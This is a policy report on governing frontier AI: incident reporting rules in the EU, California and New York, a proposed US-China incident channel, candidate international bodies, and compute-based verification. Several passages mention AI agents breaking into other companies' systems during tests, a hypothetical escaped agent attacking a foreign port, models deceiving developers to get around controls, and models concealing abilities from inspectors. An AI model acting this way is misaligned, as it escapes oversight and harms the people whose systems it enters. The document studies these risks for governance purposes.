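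A public account comes last, since victims need time to repair their systems. The company that writes it is judging its own conduct, so outside witnesses are valuable. Another incident involving Claude, separate from the four, became known through British government testers.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Events that count | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
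| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents at large developers | The state | 72 hours |

Under the EU's Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report needn't explain the cause, which answers much of the Forum's complaint about deadlines. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to find out can report later.

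SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, but they count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

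As Anthropic described them, its four incidents seem to fit none of California's categories. Nobody was reported hurt, no weights were stolen, and the company found no concealment. In Europe, the same events seem much more likely to require a report within five days, because the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, including testing. Lawyers could still argue about whether each breach was serious.

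None of these laws requires the developer to tell the victim about an incident, although data-protection and other laws may. This omission is strange, because a company whose systems an AI model has just entered can change its passwords the same day, while an authority in Sacramento or Brussels can do little to help it.

### Why the numbers don't add up

Incompatible definitions also make countries' incident totals misleading to compare. Suppose three countries each have the same 100 events in a year: ten that cause serious harm, 60 break-ins that hurt nobody, and 30 near misses. A regulator that counts only serious harm reports ten incidents, one that also counts break-ins reports 70, and one that counts near misses too reports 100. A newspaper comparing these totals would wrongly conclude that AI was ten times as dangerous in the third country as in the first.

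The OECD has tried to supply a common vocabulary. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), also from the OECD, lists 29 items that a report might contain, such as what happened, what harm followed and which system was involved. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

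Governments don't have to adopt the framework, and a common form does not by itself create a common threshold for reporting. But if every report records whether anyone was hurt and whether the model entered somebody else's system, researchers can re-sort the reports and compare similar incidents. They can't do this for events that fell below a country's threshold and were never reported. Countries that want comparable figures therefore need to record minor events somewhere, perhaps in a voluntary database, even if they keep the legal duty to report narrow. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised rapid alerts and a common way to classify incidents, but neither the United States nor China has signed.

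### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the current dialogue grew out of the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, researchers at the think tank IAPS thought a light but formal system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents was also achievable.

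Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. This was probably wise, as the chip dispute could have blocked progress on everything else. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had for the first time held a dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

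The two governments published separate texts of the leaders' agreement at the end of that week, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" and a communication channel "for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel "for AI incidents". Neither text defines "incident", as Stan (2026) noted of the American one in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This omission matters more than the different names, which matter little if both sides mean the same technology.

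They also have different long-term aims for the dialogue. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When asked whether the dialogue was enough, China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An incident channel can still work despite this disagreement, because two governments can warn each other about a runaway agent without agreeing on who should set global rules for AI.

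In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also mentioned a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary had not listed testing or human control as subjects. A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, what would qualify for a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one.

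Chinese commentators had noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a fuller agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November talks to settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens when one side doesn't. Consequences for failing to report would go far beyond anything the two governments have announced. The account also argued that without notifications, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop.

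Staffing may decide whether the channel works. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, or leaders will end up with "a channel rather than a process". The United States has no federal law specific to frontier AI that obliges developers to report incidents, so officials in Washington can pass on only what companies volunteer, what their own agencies discover or what a state such as California forwards. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give network operators at most four hours to report the more serious ones to the authorities. Chinese officials might therefore have news to pass on long before American officials do.

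### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips.

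Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither a round of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as a round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. But there is no public confirmation of a separate round, and no sign that the two sides have settled the threshold, staffing or follow-up.

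### Is it a nuclear hotline?

Journalists quickly compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also cited Cold War contacts as an example of crisis communication in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but cautioned that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to send a warning or how to respond to one. Without them, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

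This danger is the best reason for having a channel. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and began shutting down computers in a Chinese port, Beijing would see an attack from American addresses. A message admitting to an accident could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Beijing might doubt it, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message. The sender would have to offer something that a real attacker would not, such as help with stopping the agent.

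The comparison is limited because governments own nuclear warheads, while AI agents usually belong to companies. A government knows where its warheads are and who may launch them, but it may be among the last to hear that a company's agent has escaped. Leaders who called each other would still have to contact the engineers who can stop the agent. The 1963 line also served only two countries, whereas an escaped agent could affect dozens.

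Later nuclear agreements are better models. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. That wording specified which incidents required notification, which the AI agreement doesn't yet do. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres to handle notifications, so that a warning did not have to wait until a leader was available.

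The Chernobyl explosion led to another useful precedent. The Soviet Union announced the accident on 28 April 1986, two days after it happened, once workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had drawn up a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Because Sweden had independent evidence, the Soviet government could not stay silent for long. AI incidents also leave evidence in the victims' logs, but it looks like the evidence of any other break-in.

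A line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. The September agreement includes a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could help if an agent enters a military network, but officials should decide in advance which of the two channels to use.

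### Will companies report, and should they?

A company that reports an incident invites bad headlines, lawsuits and official questions. It also risks something if it hides the event and the truth comes out. On money alone, it gains by reporting when

*q* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the event becomes known anyway, *L* is the extra loss from being caught hiding it, and *c* is the cost of reporting. If reporting costs €5 million and exposure €40 million, the company should report when the chance of exposure is above one in eight. An agent that breaks into another company may well be above that line, because the victim can investigate. A near miss that only six employees know about is probably below it.

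So the objection that companies will under-report is right about near misses in particular, which are the events others could learn from with the least harm. One remedy is to make reporting them less risky. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a pilot who does so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The other remedy is to make unreported incidents more likely to come to light, through whistleblower protections and outside evaluators with access to the logs. SB 53 also requires a way for members of the public to report critical incidents, so the state doesn't depend entirely on the developers.

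The Forum's request to keep information sharing separate from legal reporting fits the first remedy, but the separation needs a limit. Without one, a company might avoid reporting a serious break-in by telling its rivals about it first. The law can protect what companies tell one another and still require them to report the break-in.

Publicly ranking companies by the number of incidents they report could make matters worse. If one company has 10 incidents and reports 9, while another has 30 and reports 6, the second looks safer even though it had more incidents and hid most of them. Regulators should be slow to treat a rising number of reports as a sign of failure, especially in the first years of a new reporting requirement. California's plan to publish anonymous, aggregated incident data from 2027 avoids this problem, but it also prevents customers from seeing which developers had incidents.

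The other objection is that an alert reveals a system's weaknesses to enemies and competitors. This was a minor concern for the 2026 tests, because advice to check that test machines cannot reach the internet doesn't help an attacker. The sender can often divide the information, giving everyone the precaution, the victims the facts about their own systems, and a trusted authority the full account. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the United States and China start in a similar way, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

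Some alerts can't be useful without revealing sensitive information. To help another country stop an AI agent that is loose in its hospital computer systems, a government might have to disclose what the model can do, how it avoids detection and which of the government's own safeguards failed. The other country will learn some of this from the damage anyway. Staying silent would protect the remaining secrets for a while, but the other country might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

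## Which institution could coordinate a shared safety agenda

A shared safety agenda is a set of research priorities, tests, rules and duties that several countries and companies pursue together. It is a bigger undertaking than an alert channel, which two governments can run with a few officials and an agreed threshold. Somebody also has to keep the agenda going between summits. Several existing organisations could do part of this work, and governments proposed or founded more in 2026.

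### Six jobs and six tests

A coordinator might do any of six jobs: convene governments and companies, assess the evidence, set standards, verify compliance, respond to emergencies, and share testing skills and computing power with countries that lack them.

One organisation would struggle to do all six well. A meeting about principles benefits from including every country, but an inspection needs a few specialists whom a developer can trust with its secrets. Somebody has to act within hours in an emergency, while a standard that 190 governments can accept may take years to draft. Helping countries also conflicts with checking them, because an agency that has just paid for a country's first AI laboratory may not want to report that the laboratory broke the rules.

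*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare one central body with a patchwork of separate ones. A central body can save effort and carry more political weight, but it may be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules put off some of the members it needs. The paper concludes that getting locked into a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork.

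Six questions help in comparing the candidates:

- Membership: does it include the countries with frontier developers, above all the United States and China?
- Technical skill: can its own people test a model or judge someone else's test?
- Access to models: can it examine a model before release, without the filters that customers get?
- Legal authority: can it oblige a company or a government to do anything?
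- Speed: can it act before the models in question are out of date?
- Legitimacy: will countries that had no part in a decision accept it as fair?

A candidate institution only has to meet the criteria that matter for its job. A panel that assesses evidence doesn't need the power to fine companies, for example, but an inspector can't do its job without access to the models.

### How the existing candidates do

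| Candidate | Membership | Technical skill | Access to models | Legal authority | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Partial: ten members, including the US but not China | Strong: several members run tests | Partial: depends on developers' goodwill, and on Washington's | None | Medium: 20 months to its first guide | Moderate: one African member |
| UN, with its Global Dialogue | Strong: 193 states | Mixed: expert panel, but no testers | None of its own | Needs a treaty or the Security Council | Slow | Strong: every state has a seat |
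| OECD and G7 | Partial: mostly rich countries, not China | Moderate: good at definitions and surveys | None: relies on companies' answers | Their AI texts are not binding | Medium | Weak outside the rich countries |
| G20 | Strong: US, China, India, EU, African Union | None: no permanent staff | None | None | Fast if leaders agree | Moderate: few small states |
| ISO and IEC (standards bodies) | Strong: American and Chinese experts both take part | Strong, though many experts work for companies | None | None until a law or contract refers to a standard | Slow: often about three years | Moderate: works by consensus |
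| Frontier Model Forum | Weak: six American companies | Strong | Strong: members own the models | None | Fast | Weak: developers speak for themselves |

Only the candidate institutions with few members have access to the models, because developers share unreleased models only with people they trust, and trust is harder to establish as a group grows.

NAAIMES is the natural choice to coordinate common testing methods, and it could influence testing beyond its ten members because anyone can follow a published method. If a Chinese institute ran the network's tests on Chinese open-weight models and published the logs, its results would be comparable with members' results without China having to join. Other institutes could download the same models and repeat the tests, which they couldn't do with closed models.

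The UN's strength is its universal membership. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

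But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion that ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Security Council can issue binding orders to states, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN therefore has the most legal authority of the six candidates in theory, but very little over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

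The G20 includes both of them and is small enough to negotiate. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that controlling AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain wanted a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

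The Financial Stability Board is a good precedent for coordinating AI safety. G20 leaders created it from a small forum of financial regulators at the London summit in April 2009, and it coordinates rules for banks from an office in Basel. It has no treaty basis and cannot fine anyone, but its members agree to follow certain standards and review one another's progress. Leaders could create a similar board for AI at a single summit, but in 2009 they had all just suffered from the same crisis. The American government is reluctant, and it could keep a sentence out of the summit's final text because the G20 works by consensus.

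The OECD is most useful for definitions and comparable statistics, which other countries can adopt without joining. Standards bodies can influence national law through trade rules. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, and a government that does so is less exposed to complaints that it is protecting its own firms. A good ISO standard for testing agents could therefore spread through national laws without a treaty on AI. However, it would probably describe the agents of three years earlier, unless its drafters limited it to methods that change slowly, such as how to report uncertainty.

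The Frontier Model Forum can pass on a warning faster than any government body, but it can't credibly verify compliance because its members are the companies it would have to inspect.

No institution on the list can verify that a country is keeping an agreement about AI, and none could organise an international response to an AI agent that had spread through several countries' networks. The channel between Washington and Beijing could carry a warning, but only between those two governments.

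### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the most prominent proposal for a new body, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when it appeared on 21 September. The version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

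The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

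It is odd to address the first request to companies, because they can promise to test their models but can't make testing mandatory for themselves or their competitors. That requires a law, which each signatory could propose at home without waiting for anyone else. Signatories in the EU already have most of such a law in place.

The proposed institution could convene states but not order them to act. The signatories give it no right to enter data centres and no power to halt training runs or impose penalties, and they name no budget or deadline. This caution is understandable in a text meant to attract signatures. A body that can only call meetings would still be worth having if it had good information, because no one currently has the job of calling them. But without access to models, it would have to wait for a developer to tell it that a model had crossed a threshold.

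According to the Stanciuc report, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Most frontier developers are therefore outside the signatories' jurisdiction, although they sell to customers inside it. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that the idea resembled a global body Anthropic had proposed.

In November, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, which shares several of these aims but doesn't create an institution. Five of the governments behind the Call for Control also signed it. So the governments missing from the Call don't all object to coordination, and some may prefer to lead their own version. This is less serious than a disagreement about AI, but it takes up a lot of diplomats' time.

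### Guterres's framework

At the end of a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He urged them to develop it within a year and to establish credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing them. Most of these already exist somewhere in partial form, and governments could assemble much of the framework from the NAAIMES guide, the OECD's reporting form and the EU's Code of Practice. Worldwide independent oversight would be new, and it is the part the US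 government is most likely to refuse.

According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Guterres said at Bridgetown that there was no single model for dealing with AI risk. He stressed comparable evaluations, common terms and lessons from serious accidents. Such a framework would be closer to a set of shared terms and methods than to a world regulator.

A year is very short by the UN's standards. In September 2024, member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to start a dialogue on AI governance. They took 11 months to settle its terms and another 11 to hold the first meeting. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do the work. The British G20 presidency could help, because it covers most of the same year and a text that the G20's members had already accepted would have a much better chance at the UN. But governments could also use each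 process as a reason to delay the other.

Before the summit, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that governments already had the roadmap for dealing with AI risks. If so, negotiators mostly need to choose among existing texts, which makes the deadline a little less unrealistic.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

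China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among WAICO's founders and describes the organisation as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

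WAICO has a founding treaty, a headquarters and members, which neither the Call for Control nor Guterres's framework has. Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no right to test models, no standards and no way to check compliance. Of the founders that these reports name, only China has developers near the frontier. WAICO could still be valuable if it persuaded those developers to let other members test their models. But it would find it hard to criticise Chinese companies, because it depends on the Chinese government for its headquarters, its most important companies and probably much of its money.

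WAICO looks better suited to spreading capacity. At the conference where he announced it, Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. Spread evenly over the 134 countries in the developing world's main negotiating bloc, that would be seven or eight people per country each year. The number is modest, but it could be enough to staff a small testing team in each country if the courses covered testing.

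Rival bodies can also share members. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised WAICO in Shanghai in July and signed the Call for Control two months later. Governments like his may be useful go-betweens, since they have reason to want the two sides' tests and definitions to match.

### Four models from other fields

Proposals for a new body usually borrow from an older one, typically the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or CERN, the European physics laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) sorts the possibilities into four types: a commission that builds scientific consensus, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership that spreads access to the technology, and a joint laboratory for safety research.

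The model from climate policy is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. AI now has two rough equivalents, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Scientific Panel, and both publish much faster. The comparison fails mainly because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that built them. Ho and colleagues also warned that there might not be enough research on AI risk to summarise and that politics could distort the summary. The first concern has eased somewhat since 2023.

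An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would carry out inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. For AI, countries might declare their largest data centres and training runs in the same way.

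The analogy with the IAEA has two serious flaws. First, nuclear material is scarce and heavy, and inspectors can weigh it (the agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb), whereas a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy without anything going missing. The second flaw, which gets less attention, is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to let the IAEA inspect their weapons programmes. The agency mostly inspects countries that gave up such weapons, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers first.

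An AI institution could start with few powers and gain more later, as the IAEA did. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force only 13 years later, in 1970. Governments strengthened its powers again in 1997, after inspectors had missed a secret programme in Iraq. An AI institution might not have 13 years to wait for stronger powers.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards and audits how well governments enforce them. It leaves certifying aircraft and punishing airlines to individual countries, and the threat of losing routes pushes countries to meet the standards. In 2014, for example, the US aviation authority judged that India's safety oversight fell short of ICAO standards, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India improved its oversight the following year.

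*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) adapts this idea. An international body would certify countries, rather than companies, whose AI regulation met agreed standards. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export chips to them. This would require no world police force, and it would give some power to countries that buy a lot of AI but sell little. In his video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron similarly argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris text.

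Aircraft need a country's permission to land there, though, and the country can refuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an AI agent can attack a foreign hospital without any such permission. ICAO standards also take about two years on average to go from proposal to adoption, and several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time.

CERN does research and regulates nobody. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone, and its members now contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year. A CERN for AI safety would pool researchers, computing power and access to frontier models. This model would suit work such as inventing a new defence, where the result depends on the best single effort. Current joint funding for AI safety is far smaller than CERN's budget. The Alignment Project, for example, has £27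 million.

A laboratory that studies dangerous models would have to keep many secrets, whereas particle physicists can publish nearly everything because a new particle gives no country a military or commercial advantage. The laboratory's members would also argue about who may work there. Ho and colleagues also worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence the models people use. Developers would be reluctant to send it their best models, and without those it might spend its money on outdated problems.

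Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, doubted that governments would agree on an ambitious new institution, because AI is central to competition between states, existing international bodies work poorly, and governments disagree about which problems come first. They instead recommended strengthening the existing bodies and the links between them. Events since then mostly support their political judgment, though WAICO is a partial exception. Their advice fits four of the six jobs well but does little for verification, because coordination between existing bodies cannot supply inspectors if none of them has any.

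### What an inspector could observe

An agreement to limit AI development works only as well as its members can detect cheating. Frontier training needs large amounts of equipment, which leaves traces.

| What the inspector examines | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales | Where the large data centres are and roughly how many chips they hold | What the chips are computing |
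| Chips on site | Their type, number and serial numbers | Chips at secret sites |
| Saved copies of a model and the records of its training | How much computing went into it, and on what data | Training on undeclared chips |
| The finished model | What it can do in tests, and whether it matches the copy on sale | Abilities that the tests miss or that the model conceals |
| Logs of a hosted model | What customers and agents do with it | What people do with downloaded copies |

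*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellites, informers and financial intelligence without the other side's permission, but it needs that permission for inspections. Some methods depend on special features in AI chips.

A rough calculation shows what an inspector could learn from outside. The computing that goes into a training run is

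*C* = *N* × *R* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* the number of operations each can do per second, *u* the share of that speed they reach in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. At 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. They pass 10²⁵, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, after 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, such a site might draw 14 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide.

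From this an inspector can tell what the site was capable of, but not how its chips were used. They could have been used to answer customers' questions for all 90 days. Someone has to look inside to find out, and developers will worry about spying.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training, including the data and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips, check that their fingerprints matched the declared training, and have short stretches of the training rerun to confirm the record. The developer could rerun them on a machine that both sides trusted, so that the model never left the building.

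A fairly small sample would be enough. If a developer uses a share *f* of its chips for a secret run and inspectors examine *k* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of the secret run's chips is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the chips are in secret use and inspectors sample 60, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of those chips. But this calculation only covers chips the inspectors know about. A country could hide others in an unregistered data centre, so the system also needs a register that tracks chips from the factory onwards. Such a register is more feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

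Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed computing limit catches fewer dangerous models each year. Someone can also make an existing model more dangerous with a little extra training, or steal one. For an agreement based on capabilities, as the Call for Control envisages, inspectors have to test the model itself. They can compare a short code calculated from the weights to confirm that a company is selling the model they tested, since changing any weight would almost certainly change the code. But they can't be sure the model behaved normally during the test.

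The 1972 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covered what each side could check without the other's permission, using satellites and similar means. Regular inspections on the ground came only with a treaty in 1987. An early AI agreement between the United States and China might similarly cover the number and location of large data centres before it covered anything inside them.

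### Washington's objections

The US government opposes most global governance of AI. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies in which each can contribute to new technology, as an alternative to both global governance and national self-sufficiency (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

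President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026) and called oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He said America wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

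There are at least two arguments against a global body. One is that it would slow innovation. The other is that it would undermine sovereignty, because if countries without frontier developers can vote for restrictions that don't burden them, an American company may have to obey rules that American voters never accepted. The administration also expects to win a race with China, so it has little reason to accept limits on the US lead.

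Some of the replies in the Security Council came from American companies. Amodei asked governments to agree never to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Miliband argued that governments should believe developers when they admit they can't be left to prevent a disaster. Yoshua Bengio said AI acting outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on safety (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

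These replies don't fully answer the sovereignty objection, but it applies poorly to much of what Amodei asked for. A shared method for testing models would take no decisions away from Congress. A body that could halt a training run in Texas would, but no Council member has formally proposed one. Other countries also have a sovereignty concern, because their people may have to live with the effects of American models without a vote in American elections.

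The administration is right that a badly designed rule can delay a useful product for little benefit, but its actions are less absolute than its speeches. It belongs to NAAIMES, agreed to an incident channel with China in the same week as Trump's speech, and has six companies signed up to outside audits. A negotiator would do well to describe new work as an extension of these arrangements and to avoid the phrase "global governance".

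China takes a different position in public. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that it isn't opposed to international oversight within the UN, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's. China risks little by taking this position while the United States is certain to refuse. No one has tested whether China would let foreign inspectors into one of its data centres, which would be better evidence of its support for oversight.

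### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries will use frontier models without ever building one. The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit, which was mainly about these countries. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no chance to give their views on the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

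The two demands deal with different dangers. A kill switch would stop the services that Barbados buys, for example if a model that handles tax records began to leak them. Liability is meant to deal with harm the switch can't stop, such as an agent attacking the bank from a server in another country. If hospitals have come to depend on the model, turning it off could hurt patients, so a government needs a fallback before it can credibly threaten to use the switch.

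A country of under 300,000 people has little bargaining power over a company like OpenAI. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community would have more if they negotiated together, and they could demand the same contract terms, incident notices and local-language tests. But they would still be a small market, and a large company could leave it without losing much revenue.

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, to give every country basic computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

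Sharing GPUs makes sense because testing comes in bursts. A country that needs 100 GPUs for four weeks a year would leave its own set idle 92 per cent of the time. Ten such countries could take turns using the same 100 GPUs, which would then be in use for 40 weeks a year. They would all want the GPUs in the same week when an important model came out, but they could then run one set of tests together, with each country adding tests in its own languages.

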